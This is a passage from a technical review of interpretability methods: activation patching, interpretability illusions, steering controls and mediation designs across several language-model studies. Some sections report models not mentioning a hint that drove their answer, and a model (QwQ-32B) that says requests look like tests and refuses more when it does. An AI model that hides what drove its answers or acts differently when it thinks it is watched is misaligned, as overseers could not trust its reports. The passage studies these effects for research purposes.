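The four flips towards "True" rule out a perfectly uniform push. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so most of the flips must have been on true statements. We would expect this if the features carried information about truth. But a uniform push would flip the least confident answers first, and a model told to lie may be least confident when it answers "True" to a true statement.

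Tiwari and colleagues offer both interpretations. They say that the shared features carry the probe's truth signal, but one of their captions reads "The fixed output bias, not factual correctness, is what the shared features control". Their main conclusion is only that a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to its effect on the answer, so it holds under either interpretation. The stronger claim, that a statement's truth affects the answer through these features, needs an experiment that separates truth from the word "False".

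Buchan's study of sycophancy made this kind of comparison by testing the model on each topic with two users who took opposite sides. Steering along a direction specific to sycophancy should not change agreement with correct statements, while a uniform push towards "NO" should reduce all agreement equally. Steering reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with correct statements by 14%, from similar starting levels, so neither explanation accounts for the results on its own.

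For the truth features, a team could have the model answer "A" or "B" and swap which letter means "True". If the features encode whether a statement is true, the effect of the ablation should follow the meaning rather than the letter. If they only favour a particular word, the effect should shrink or disappear once that word is no longer an option. Without running the model again, the team could also subtract a constant from the original logit differences, large enough to flip as many answers as the ablation did, and check whether the answers flip for the same statements.

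## Checking that the intervention tests the named variable

Suppose a team patches a direction it calls "harmfulness", and refusals rise while the outputs stay readable. The patch changed the behaviour, but the label could still be wrong. The patch may have opened a route through the network that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. Or it may have worked for a reason unrelated to harmfulness, such as its size, in which case many other edits at the same place would have had the same effect.

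### How a direction can borrow its effect

A patch can replace a whole component or only the part of its activation that lies along one direction. Let a_A and a_B be the component's activations on prompts A and B, and let v be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B along v turns a_B into:

a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B) v

This changes the output as intended only if the activations differ along v between the two prompts and later layers respond to changes along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Let u be a *disconnected* direction, along which the activations differ between the prompts but which no later layer reads. Let w be a *dormant* direction, which later layers do read but along which the activations are the same on both prompts. If u and w have length 1 and are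 perpendicular, we can combine them:

v = (u + w) / √2

The activations are equal along w, so only u contributes to the difference between the prompts:

v·a_A − v·a_B = (u·a_A − u·a_B) / √2

The patch adds this amount along v. Since v points partly along w, the activation moves along w by:

½ (u·a_A − u·a_B)

The difference along u determines the size of the patch, and the patch affects the output through w. Patching either direction alone would do nothing, because no later layer uses u and both prompts have the same value along w. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

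Their smallest example is a network with an input x and three hidden values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. The output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x in ordinary runs. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
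| The direction (h1 + h2)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h1 and h2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the combined direction has the same effect as patching h3, even though h2 is always 0 in an ordinary run. But in the last row, replacing h1 and h2 in full has no effect, so together they do not carry x to the output.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Its S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, signal to the name movers whether the repeated name came first or second. A single direction might carry this signal, so they searched for one with *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired output.

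They ran the search inside the feedforward network of layer 8 and again in the residual stream just after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this feedforward network, so the search inside it should have failed.

A feedforward network multiplies its hidden activations by an output matrix before adding the result to the residual stream, so any part of the activations that this matrix maps to zero can't affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues could therefore split the direction into a part that can affect later layers and a part that can't. They made a similar split in the residual stream, based on what the name movers read.

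The table gives results from the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the two names. The middle column shows the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that the patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
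|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that later layers read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that they don't read | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that they don't read | 13.9% | 0.4% |

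In the feedforward network, patching one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the entire activation slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The residual stream direction passed both checks. The heads in layers 7 and 8 also write to it, as expected if it carries their signal.

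Makelov and colleagues could find a direction with a stronger effect even after they replaced the feedforward network's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so finding such a direction is not evidence that a network has learned to carry the signal.

They then tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Using 40 pairs of facts the model knew, they patched from one subject into another. For example, they patched from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" to make the model answer "Rome". The directions they found often changed the answer, but patching the whole feedforward activation had a negligible effect. The directions also stopped working when their unread part was removed.

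This result is relevant to model editing. Makelov and colleagues proved that any such patch has an equivalent *rank-one edit*, a simple permanent change to the feedforward network's output matrix that produces the same output at the patched token. Earlier researchers were puzzled that they could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. A dormant route would explain this, because an edit could change the answer without overwriting a stored fact.

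Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common. Suppose one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, with an unrelated feedforward network between them. The network takes the residual stream as input, so its hidden activations vary with the signal. Those activations usually have four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect the network's output. The remaining dimensions can usually produce any output, including the one that the receiving component responds to. The network therefore has both ingredients of the illusion, even though it plays no part in the task. This argument is informal, and Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion in only two tasks.

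Researchers can check for the illusion by patching the whole component and by repeating the direction patch without the part of the direction that later computation does not read. They can also search for a direction in the residual stream, since a signal from an earlier layer must pass through the residual stream at the token where it was written.

### What remains in dispute

In January 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published a reply to the 2023 paper. They argued that its definition of an illusion also covers some explanations researchers would want to accept, and they attributed its practical examples to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Geiger, who had led the development of distributed alignment search, also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the 2023 paper.

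The toy network shows why the definition is open to dispute. In ordinary runs, x sets the value along (h1 + h2)/√2, and changing this value changes the output, so the direction meets the definition of a mediator. Patching the perpendicular direction, (h1 − h2)/√2, from the same run gives an output of −3. The two directions have effects of +4 and −4, so the network arguably contains two mediators that cancel in ordinary runs.

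Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent. They also note that rotating the coordinates of the toy network's hidden layer puts the combined direction in the place of h3, so the distinction between real and illusory routes is artificial there. They argue that language models are different because the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as a feedforward network and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that almost every feedforward network between two communicating components contains a pair of mediators that cancel each other out.

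This is a good argument against claiming that the layer 8 feedforward network carries the order of the names. It is less helpful for choosing between directions *within* a component, where no boundary rules out a rotation. A team that finds such a direction should report its effect alongside that of patching the whole component, and claim only that the direction can control the answer.

The objection about training has some support. Makelov and colleagues say that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small data set, and they fitted their factual-recall directions to individual pairs of facts. Overfitting explains the indirect-object results less well, because they come from prompts held out from the search.

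### Three kinds of evidence about an explanation

An edit can also act through a pathway the model normally uses and still provide little evidence about the named variable. Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested this in *What Would Falsify It?* with a variable whose effect on behaviour was known. He added a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points.

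When asked why they had chosen the option, the models rarely mentioned the expert, at most 1.8% of the time in three of the four models eventually tested and 6.4% in the other. A model might use the cue to write its explanation without mentioning the cue, or it might make up a reason from the answer alone. The transcripts don't show which happens, so Eftekharizadeh looked for internal evidence that the explanation depends on the cue. The experiment fixed the model's earlier answer in the prompt, so that interventions could change only the explanation.

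The table shows three kinds of evidence that researchers commonly offer for such a claim, with a control for each.

| Evidence | What might produce it without the cue | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for any text | Random components of the same type from the same layers |
| Patching activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with a neutral sentence of the same length |
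| A direction predicts which option the cue named | The model encodes the option but does not use it here | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, and a random direction that matches the covariance of the activations |

In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 components reproduced 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components did. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the threshold of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The effect was 0.57 times its spread across questions, also below the threshold of 2.

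Eftekharizadeh next patched activations from the answering run into the explanation run and measured the resulting shift in next-token probabilities as a fraction of the shift caused by changing the cue. The fraction was 0.194 when the two runs had the same cue and 0.189 when they had different cues. A researcher who tried only one of these patches might have reported that it carried the cue's effect into the explanation run.

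To separate the two possibilities, let Δ be the effect with the original cue and Δ′ the effect with the other cue:

- generic part: G = (Δ + Δ′) / 2 = 0.1915
- cue-specific part: C = (Δ′ − Δ) / 2 = −0.0025

Almost all of the effect was generic. Eftekharizadeh traced it to misalignment. The same words were at different positions in the runs, so the patch wrote activations from the cue onto other parts of the prompt. With a neutral sentence of the same length, C was −0.0009, with a 95% interval of −0.020 to 0.011. For the generic part in that condition, the appendix gives −0.005 with an interval of −0.050 to 0.035, which includes zero, although the main text describes it as clearly nonzero.

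The neutral sentence has to be neutral in meaning as well as length. When it named an option that didn't exist, G was −0.053, about ten times as large. Apparently, an expert recommending an impossible answer is unusual enough to change the computation. These tests covered only 40 questions and one model, so they don't rule out a small cue-specific effect.

### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

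The third kind of evidence received the most thorough test. For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded how the activations changed when the cue named a different option, then used these changes to estimate a vector for each option. The difference between two options' vectors gave a direction for switching the cue between them. On new questions, these directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the squared change in activations (R²), so the cue was easy to decode.

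One intervention erased the activation's component along this direction, and another replaced that component with its value under the other cue. Eftekharizadeh made both edits at the last token before the answer and measured their effect at the start of the explanation. In the table, 100% would mean the edit moved the next-token probabilities as far as changing the cue did. The ranges are 95% intervals.

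| Model | Cue's effect on answers | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 0.938 | 0.00% (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02% (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 0.972 | −0.001% (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012% (0.001 to 0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.955 | 0.28% (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00% (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 0.941 | −0.06% (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047% (0.020 to 0.075) |

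Even the largest effect was less than a third of one percent of the natural change. Decodability also did not reliably predict how much the cue influenced the answer, since R² was almost the same in the two Llama models even though the cue affected the larger model's answers twice as much.

An effect counted as specific only if it was distinguishable from zero and the upper end of the interval for the control's share of it was below one half. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction had a larger effect than erasing the covariance-matched direction in all three random draws. But erasing directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The edits were of similar size, so a larger control edit does not explain this. A team that used only the covariance-matched control might have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

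But the scrambled directions still partly reflect the cue. Eftekharizadeh shuffled the option labels separately for each question but fitted the directions to the same activation changes, all of which came from changing the cue. Any direction built this way is a weighted sum of the cue's effects. In Llama-3.2-1B, changing the cue moved the activations 36–39% as far along the scrambled directions as along the real ones, compared with about 8% for covariance-matched directions.

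Some of the 61–76% could therefore be a real effect of the cue, through a direction that mixes up the options. The control could then reject a genuine effect. Failing the control is good evidence that the direction's effect doesn't depend on *which* option the expert named, but weaker evidence that the cue plays no role. Eftekharizadeh likewise describes the control as a stress test that does not isolate the identity of the cue.

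A failed control leaves the claim unproven, but the model might still use the cue elsewhere. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, which was layer 2 or 3 in every model. Early layers tend to represent information from the prompt most literally, regardless of where the model later uses it.

### The model that passed

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested after the other three, met the standard. Replacing the activation along the cue direction had a detectable effect, and both controls produced much less than half that effect in all three random draws. There are several reasons to treat this as weak evidence.

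Interventions along different directions can make edits of different sizes, even if every direction has length 1. If an activation has a value of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, erasing the first makes an edit 20 times as large. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edits. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing activations along the cue direction made an edit about three times as large as along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as along the covariance-matched ones.

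The method creates this imbalance because it sets the edit's size to the distance that the activations move along a direction when the cue changes. A direction fitted to the cue will therefore nearly always get a larger edit than its controls. The scrambled directions produced 16–23% of the cue direction's effect with edits 36–39% as large. If effects were proportional to edit size, equal edits would raise their share to roughly 42–65%, which could push the result past the limit. This proportionality is an assumption, and Eftekharizadeh leaves an experiment with equal edits to future work.

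Replacing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's earlier answer. That answer stayed fixed, so the original cue agreed with it and the replacement cue contradicted it. The explanation might depend on this agreement, regardless of which option the expert named.

The three random draws do not replicate the effect either, because they change only the controls and leave the cue's own effect the same. An earlier result had already failed to replicate. In a preliminary set of questions, *erasing* the direction had an effect of 0.18% with an interval that excluded zero, but the final test gave −0.06% with an interval that included zero.

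### What each control rules out

| Control | If the real intervention has a clearly larger effect, this counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | Any push of this length would work | Any direction with some structure would work |
| Covariance-matched direction | Any direction along which activations usually vary would work | The fitting procedure, or a related variable, produces the effect |
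| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The fitting procedure would produce the effect whatever the labels | The real labels go along with another variable |
| Neutral donor of the same length | Patching in any other run's activations would work | The two donors differ in more than the variable |
| Edit of equal size | The real edit worked because it was larger | The direction carries a different variable |

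The last control, matching the size of the edits, needs to be combined with each of the others. It cannot show that the direction is the right one, but without it, a control direction may fail to produce the effect only because its edit was much smaller.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how much the choice of control direction can matter. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as changing verbs from the present to the past tense, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then steered with a *function vector*, the average output of selected attention heads on prompts with correct examples. The table compares this vector with others of the same length. A score of 1 means that steering produced as large an improvement as patching in the final token's activations from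 the correct prompt at every later layer.

| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, translation |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Another task's function vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Difference between correct and shuffled prompts | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of that difference over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

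In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the function vector, so the effect was not specific to the task. The effect was specific in Llama, but the study tested only one task in each model, so the difference could come from either the model or the task. With the random direction as the only control, the function vector would have appeared specific in both models. That single random direction also had a sizeable negative effect in Llama, so a team should test many random directions before treating their effect as the baseline.

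Even in Llama, the vector's specific effect did not show that the vector imitates what happens in an ordinary run. The vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to the natural length, their scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. Copying the final token's actual activation from the correct prompt at that one layer also scored near zero, at 0.014 and −0.015. The models may represent the task at other tokens or over several layers, but these steering results are not evidence that they represent it at the final token in that layer.

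### Removing the vector at a later layer

Steering might work because the model quickly converts the added vector into its own representation of the task. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. The subtraction removes the original vector from the residual stream but leaves whatever the layers in between have computed from it. If those layers have built a lasting representation of the task, the behaviour should persist after the subtraction.

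Shih and colleagues tried eight vectors in each model, covering four tasks, and kept the seven per model that had a clear steering effect. In all 14 cases, removing the vector early eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they waited until layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama to remove the vector. By then, comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer, starting at layers 9–15 in Qwen and 8–10 in Llama. They therefore found no evidence that the models had quickly built a self-sustaining representation of the task.

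The test shows how long an effect depends on the vector, not whether the vector carries a mediator. For example, the name movers read the signal about name order from layer 9 onwards, so removing it just after layer 8 should eliminate its effect, even though the model uses it. An effect that survived the subtraction would not prove mediation either, since an unnatural push can also leave lasting changes. A team can use the test to narrow down which layers respond to a vector, then examine what those layers do with it.

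### Testing the variable by its consequences

A more demanding test is whether the model uses the edited value as the variable's name implies. To build a case where they knew what should happen, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activations at the token for this bit to represent its opposite, but left the written token unchanged.

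If the edit changes the model's record of the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank (the number of independent directions they change). The test included only cases where the edited and original states lead to different answers.

An edit that only pushed the model towards one answer could also have scored well, so a control kept the edit fixed and changed the next move. The model's answer changed to match, and it gave the answer for the actual move 57 and 68 percentage points more often than the answer for the alternative move. These results support the view that the edited activations are the model's record of the state, at least in a model trained to write its state down.

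Steering with a function vector looked almost as successful in the first version of this task, producing the desired next state in 64% of cases. But only 6–13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that hold the hidden bit. The rest did not directly change the model's record of that bit, though later layers might have converted it into such a change.

The function vectors for ordinary language tasks failed a similar test of what they represent. Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. If the vectors had promoted the correct answer, their effect should have moved to the other label after the swap. Instead, the part of the effect that followed the correct answer was negative in both models, and another part stayed with the same label.

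## Experiments that separate a mediator from a by-product

An intervention can pass all of these controls without showing whether the input's usual effect runs through the variable or bypasses it. To find out, researchers need experiments in which the two explanations predict different results.

Suppose a team has pairs of prompts that differ in X. Within each pair, an internal variable M changes and so does the behaviour Y. The team also suspects that another component, N, plays a part. At least four accounts fit these observations:

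- *Mediator*: X sets M, and M produces the whole change in Y.
- *By-product*: X sets both M and N, but only N affects Y.
- *Common cause*: another feature of the prompts, W, changes along with X. W sets M and also affects Y through N, while X affects neither M nor Y.
- *Parallel routes*: X sets both M and N, and each produces half of the change in Y.

The table shows how Y should respond to four interventions under each account. The last column shows what should happen in ordinary runs if the team changes X without changing W.

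| Account | Change the prompt, hold M fixed | Keep the prompt, change M | Change the prompt, hold N fixed | Give M its value from a third prompt | Change X but not W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | No change | Full change | Full change | Y matches the third prompt | M and Y change |
| By-product | Full change | No change | No change | No change | M and Y change |
| Common cause | Full change | No change | No change | No change | Neither changes |
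| Parallel routes | Half | Half | Half | Y moves part of the way | M and Y change |

A *blocking* design runs the second prompt with M held at its value from the first. This reduces the effect of changing the prompt by the natural indirect effect (NIE). Running the first prompt with only M changed to its value from the second gives the pure indirect effect (PIE).

Blocking N is most useful when blocking M doesn't change the effect, because M could then be a by-product or one of two routes that can each produce the whole effect alone. If M is a by-product, blocking N removes the effect. If M and N can each produce the effect alone, blocking N doesn't change it either, and the team has to block both at once to remove it.

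A *value swap* replaces M with its value from a third prompt and checks whether the output changes to match. It works best when M has several possible values. If the model can answer only "yes" or "no", an edit that merely damages M may produce the other answer and look like a successful swap. If the model chooses among five names, damage that made it pick at random from the four wrong ones would produce the third prompt's name only 25% of the time.

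The by-product and common-cause accounts predict the same result for each of the four interventions. Telling them apart requires changing X and W separately, as in a crossed design.

### Cutting one link in a bracket model

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested these ideas on a task with known rules. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". A closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the *top of the stack*, so a model needs to know that bracket's type to predict a closing bracket.

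The model might also track *depth*, the number of brackets currently open, and *distance*, how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs. Probes partly recovered both, with predictions that had a correlation of 0.67 with true depth and 0.35 with true distance, but these correlations fell on longer or more deeply nested strings. The distance probe ranked distances better than chance, but its squared error was higher than if it had always guessed the average. At closing brackets, the second layer's head put about 98% of its attention on the top of the stack, compared with about 1% if its attention had been spread evenly.

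The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each intervention removed. The first three rows come from one model. The last row is an average over four models trained on harder strings, and it counts only bracket pairs at least ten positions apart.

| Intervention | Accuracy lost | Accuracy lost with a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | 1.5 | 48.5 |
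| Remove 32 distance directions | 45.8 | 75.1 |
| Mask attention to the top of the stack | 96.7 | 1.4 |

Removing the depth directions from the harder models did not reduce accuracy, but cutting attention to one token destroyed the behaviour. The random link is a weak comparison because it usually carries little attention, although the same position had no link of similar strength to the one cut.

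The random directions did more damage than the chosen ones, which is unusual. Random directions probably overlap with the model's representation of the bracket type, while the distance directions mostly do not. Sharma and colleagues matched the number of directions but not the size of the edits, so the random edits may also have been larger.

These results don't show that depth and distance are by-products. The probes read the output of the last layer, after the attention step has retrieved the bracket. If the ablation was also done there, as the description suggests, it could not show whether the attention step had used the directions earlier.

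An appendix describes a test of that step. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. When Sharma and colleagues removed 8 to 32 of the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the top of the stack fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. The model may therefore use these directions to find the right bracket, but not afterwards. However, the appendix doesn't compare this result with removing random directions from the queries and keys, and removing eight random directions from the residual stream had already done a lot of damage. The claim that only the top of the stack is "causally used" is too strong.

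They also replaced an opening bracket with one of another type and patched in activations from the original run at the closing bracket. Patching before the second layer's attention recovered none of the correct answers, while patching after it recovered all of them. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the perfect recovery follows from the architecture, because the rest of the computation depends only on the restored state. The earlier patch's failure is more informative because it shows that the answer had not yet reached the closing position.

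In a similar experiment on sentences, Sharma and colleagues trained four networks to make a verb agree with its subject, then masked the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject. Accuracy fell to chance in three networks. In the fourth, the first layer carried part of the information, and accuracy collapsed only when they masked the link in both layers. A team that masked only the second layer of this network would have underestimated how much the network depends on attention to the subject, so a team may have to block a second route.

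### Swapping the name a model is about to write

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers have trained probes to read the final answer from activations partway through this text, and have sometimes treated success as evidence that the model has already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that the probe may instead be reading the next word. A chain of thought often includes several candidate answers, and just before one appears, the activations must carry what the model needs to write it.

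They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and kept the cases it solved. They examined the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one. A probe identified the next name 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. A probe of the same design identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%.

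This pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. The final answer was easier to decode than the next option the model mentioned. The reason is unclear because the model, task, token positions and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment.

Han and colleagues first tried steering to find out what the activations do. They pushed the layer 20 activations along the gradient of the probe's preference for another candidate, with a push 40% as long as the activations themselves. They had decided in advance to check that the same push could change the model's answer when applied where the model gives it. It changed none of 400 answers. The code was acting on the model, since pushes before wrong candidates changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, but they declared the experiment uninterpretable because the method had failed its check. Without this check,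 a failure to change the final answer by steering at an earlier token might have looked like evidence that the activations there don't matter.

They then tried a value swap, which they label exploratory because they designed it after seeing the first result. When the model was about to write candidate B, they replaced its layer 20 activations at that token with those from a point in the same text where it was about to write candidate C. The table compares this swap with swaps from other donors.

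| Source of the new activations | Next name is C | Next name is still B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Just before C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| Random position in the same text | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| Just before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

Activations from the random donor often stopped the model from writing B, so foreign activations can disrupt the text. But they rarely made it write C, whereas activations from just before C usually did. The next name therefore follows the value in the activations. Han and colleagues add that this is largely to be expected, since the full state before a name must carry what later layers need to write it.

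The final answer changed in two of the 397 swapped cases (0.5%) and in one of the 397 cases without an intervention (0.3%). Swapping the activations therefore affects the next name but has hardly any visible effect on the final answer. Han and colleagues did not set a limit in advance for what would count as no effect, and they don't claim to have shown that there is none. Two changes in 397 cases give a rough 95% upper limit of 1.8%, so the swap probably changes no more than about one answer in 50 on these puzzles.

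A parallel route from the puzzle to the answer could explain part of this result. The puzzle remained in context after the swap, and the model solved 98.7% of the puzzles, so it could name the wrong candidate, return to the puzzle and still reach the right answer. The swapped activations might then contribute to the answer even though the puzzle text is enough without them. Preventing later tokens from attending to the puzzle could test this, but it might break the reasoning altogether.

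### Dividing a fall in refusals among three routes

Reasoning models sometimes write that a request looks like a test, and researchers have found that steering a model away from evaluation awareness makes it refuse less often. The steering vector might reduce refusal by reducing that awareness, or it might overlap with a direction that controls refusal directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these possibilities in QwQ-32B.

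Researchers sampled three responses to each of 440 unsafe requests. In 108 of the 1,320 responses, the model's reasoning described the request as a test. The model refused in about 94% of these 108 responses, compared with about 60% of all responses. Describing a request as a test therefore predicts refusal, but the request being blatantly harmful could cause both the description and the refusal.

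To intervene, Feng and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed the selected neurons at their average values in the other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons almost eliminated statements about tests, and refusals fell as well. The intervention could have reduced refusals by three routes:

- It removes statements about a test from the reasoning, which the model reads when it writes its answer.
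- It changes the model's internal state in other ways, for instance by weakening awareness that the model never states.
- It reduces what the neurons add along the *refusal direction*, which Feng and colleagues obtained by subtracting average activations on prompts the model answers from those on prompts it refuses.

To check the first route, they looked at requests where the reasoning never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing as many random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. Removing mentions of a test can't explain this drop, because there were none to remove.

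They then compared three conditions, or *arms*: no intervention, the full intervention, and an intervention that restored what the neurons would have added along the refusal direction. With 10,000 neurons, the refusal rates were 59.7%, 54.0% and 57.3%. Restoring that component recovered 3.3 of the 5.7 percentage points lost. They divided the remaining drop by whether the original response had mentioned a test. The brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

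| Neurons fixed | Change in refusals | Responses that had mentioned a test | Other internal changes | Write to the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | −5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | −9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

Statements about a test account for little of the drop, partly because they appeared in only 8% of responses. The percentages in the table also imply that refusals in those responses fell by only about 3 to 6 points. The model still refused most of those requests without mentioning a test. For refusal, the statements look mostly like a by-product.

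Results on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, support the same conclusion. The model refused at nearly the same rate with steering (23.1%) as with 10,000 neurons fixed (22.3%), but it mentioned a test in 11.0% of its responses with steering and only 1.5% with the neurons fixed.

The other two shares are harder to interpret. The write to the refusal direction might be how awareness produces refusal. If awareness activates a neuron that pushes towards refusal, awareness still causes the refusal, even though Feng and colleagues count the push as a separate route. The refusal direction is also only an estimate. Using one direction from layer 44 throughout, instead of a separate one for each layer, gave shares of 35% and 55%.

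Feng and colleagues treat the "other internal changes" as an upper limit on the contribution of unstated awareness. But the intervention also weakens unstated awareness in responses that had mentioned a test, and that effect appears in another column of the table. The sum of the two columns, between 43% and 52%, is a safer limit. Even this assumes that the write to the refusal direction includes no effect of awareness.

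The experiment also lacks a fourth arm, in which only the write to the refusal direction changes. The existing comparison measures the effect of that write when the neurons' other contributions have also changed. If the write interacts with those contributions, changing it alone could have a different effect, as the NIE and PIE of one component can differ. With the fourth arm, the team could measure the interaction instead of assigning it to one of the routes.

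### Readability and steering during training

A variable could begin as a by-product and become a mediator as later layers learn to use it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for this change at eight points in training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The tasks tested simple contrasts between answers, sometimes with distracting cues or an answer that the model already favoured.

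Xun measured how well a probe could read the target variable from the residual stream and how well the model's own answer scores distinguished the right cases. Xun also measured how much steering along the probe's direction changed the answer, compared with steering along random directions of the same length.

The variable was decodable long before the model could use it to answer well. At the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, the probe already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The AUROC of the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers rose from 0.524, close to chance, to 0.909 at the end of training.

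In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering had an effect within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. It made the answers worse in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, and improved them in one, the largest model at step 8,000. That improvement had disappeared by step 16,000. If random directions give a normal distribution, we would expect about two of 48 results to fall outside this range by chance, so one isolated improvement is weak evidence.

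The subtitle, *Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal*, therefore goes further than the data. The variable was already readable at the first checkpoint, so Xun didn't observe it becoming readable. Xun also didn't observe a lasting change from inert to causal. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases that allowed a comparison, but nothing measured at these checkpoints could have come before it.

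Running the probe on an untrained network would show whether the models had learned anything by step 1,000. If the probe scored almost as well on the untrained network, it might be detecting the wording of the prompt, which even a random network can preserve in its activations.

The steering test also becomes less sensitive as the models grow. Xun estimated a noise floor for each model size from the effects of random directions. In units of the answer score, the floor was 0.029 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 for the 12-billion-parameter model, while the largest effect in any model was 0.016. By Xun's rule, effects below the floor are unresolved, including the one improvement.

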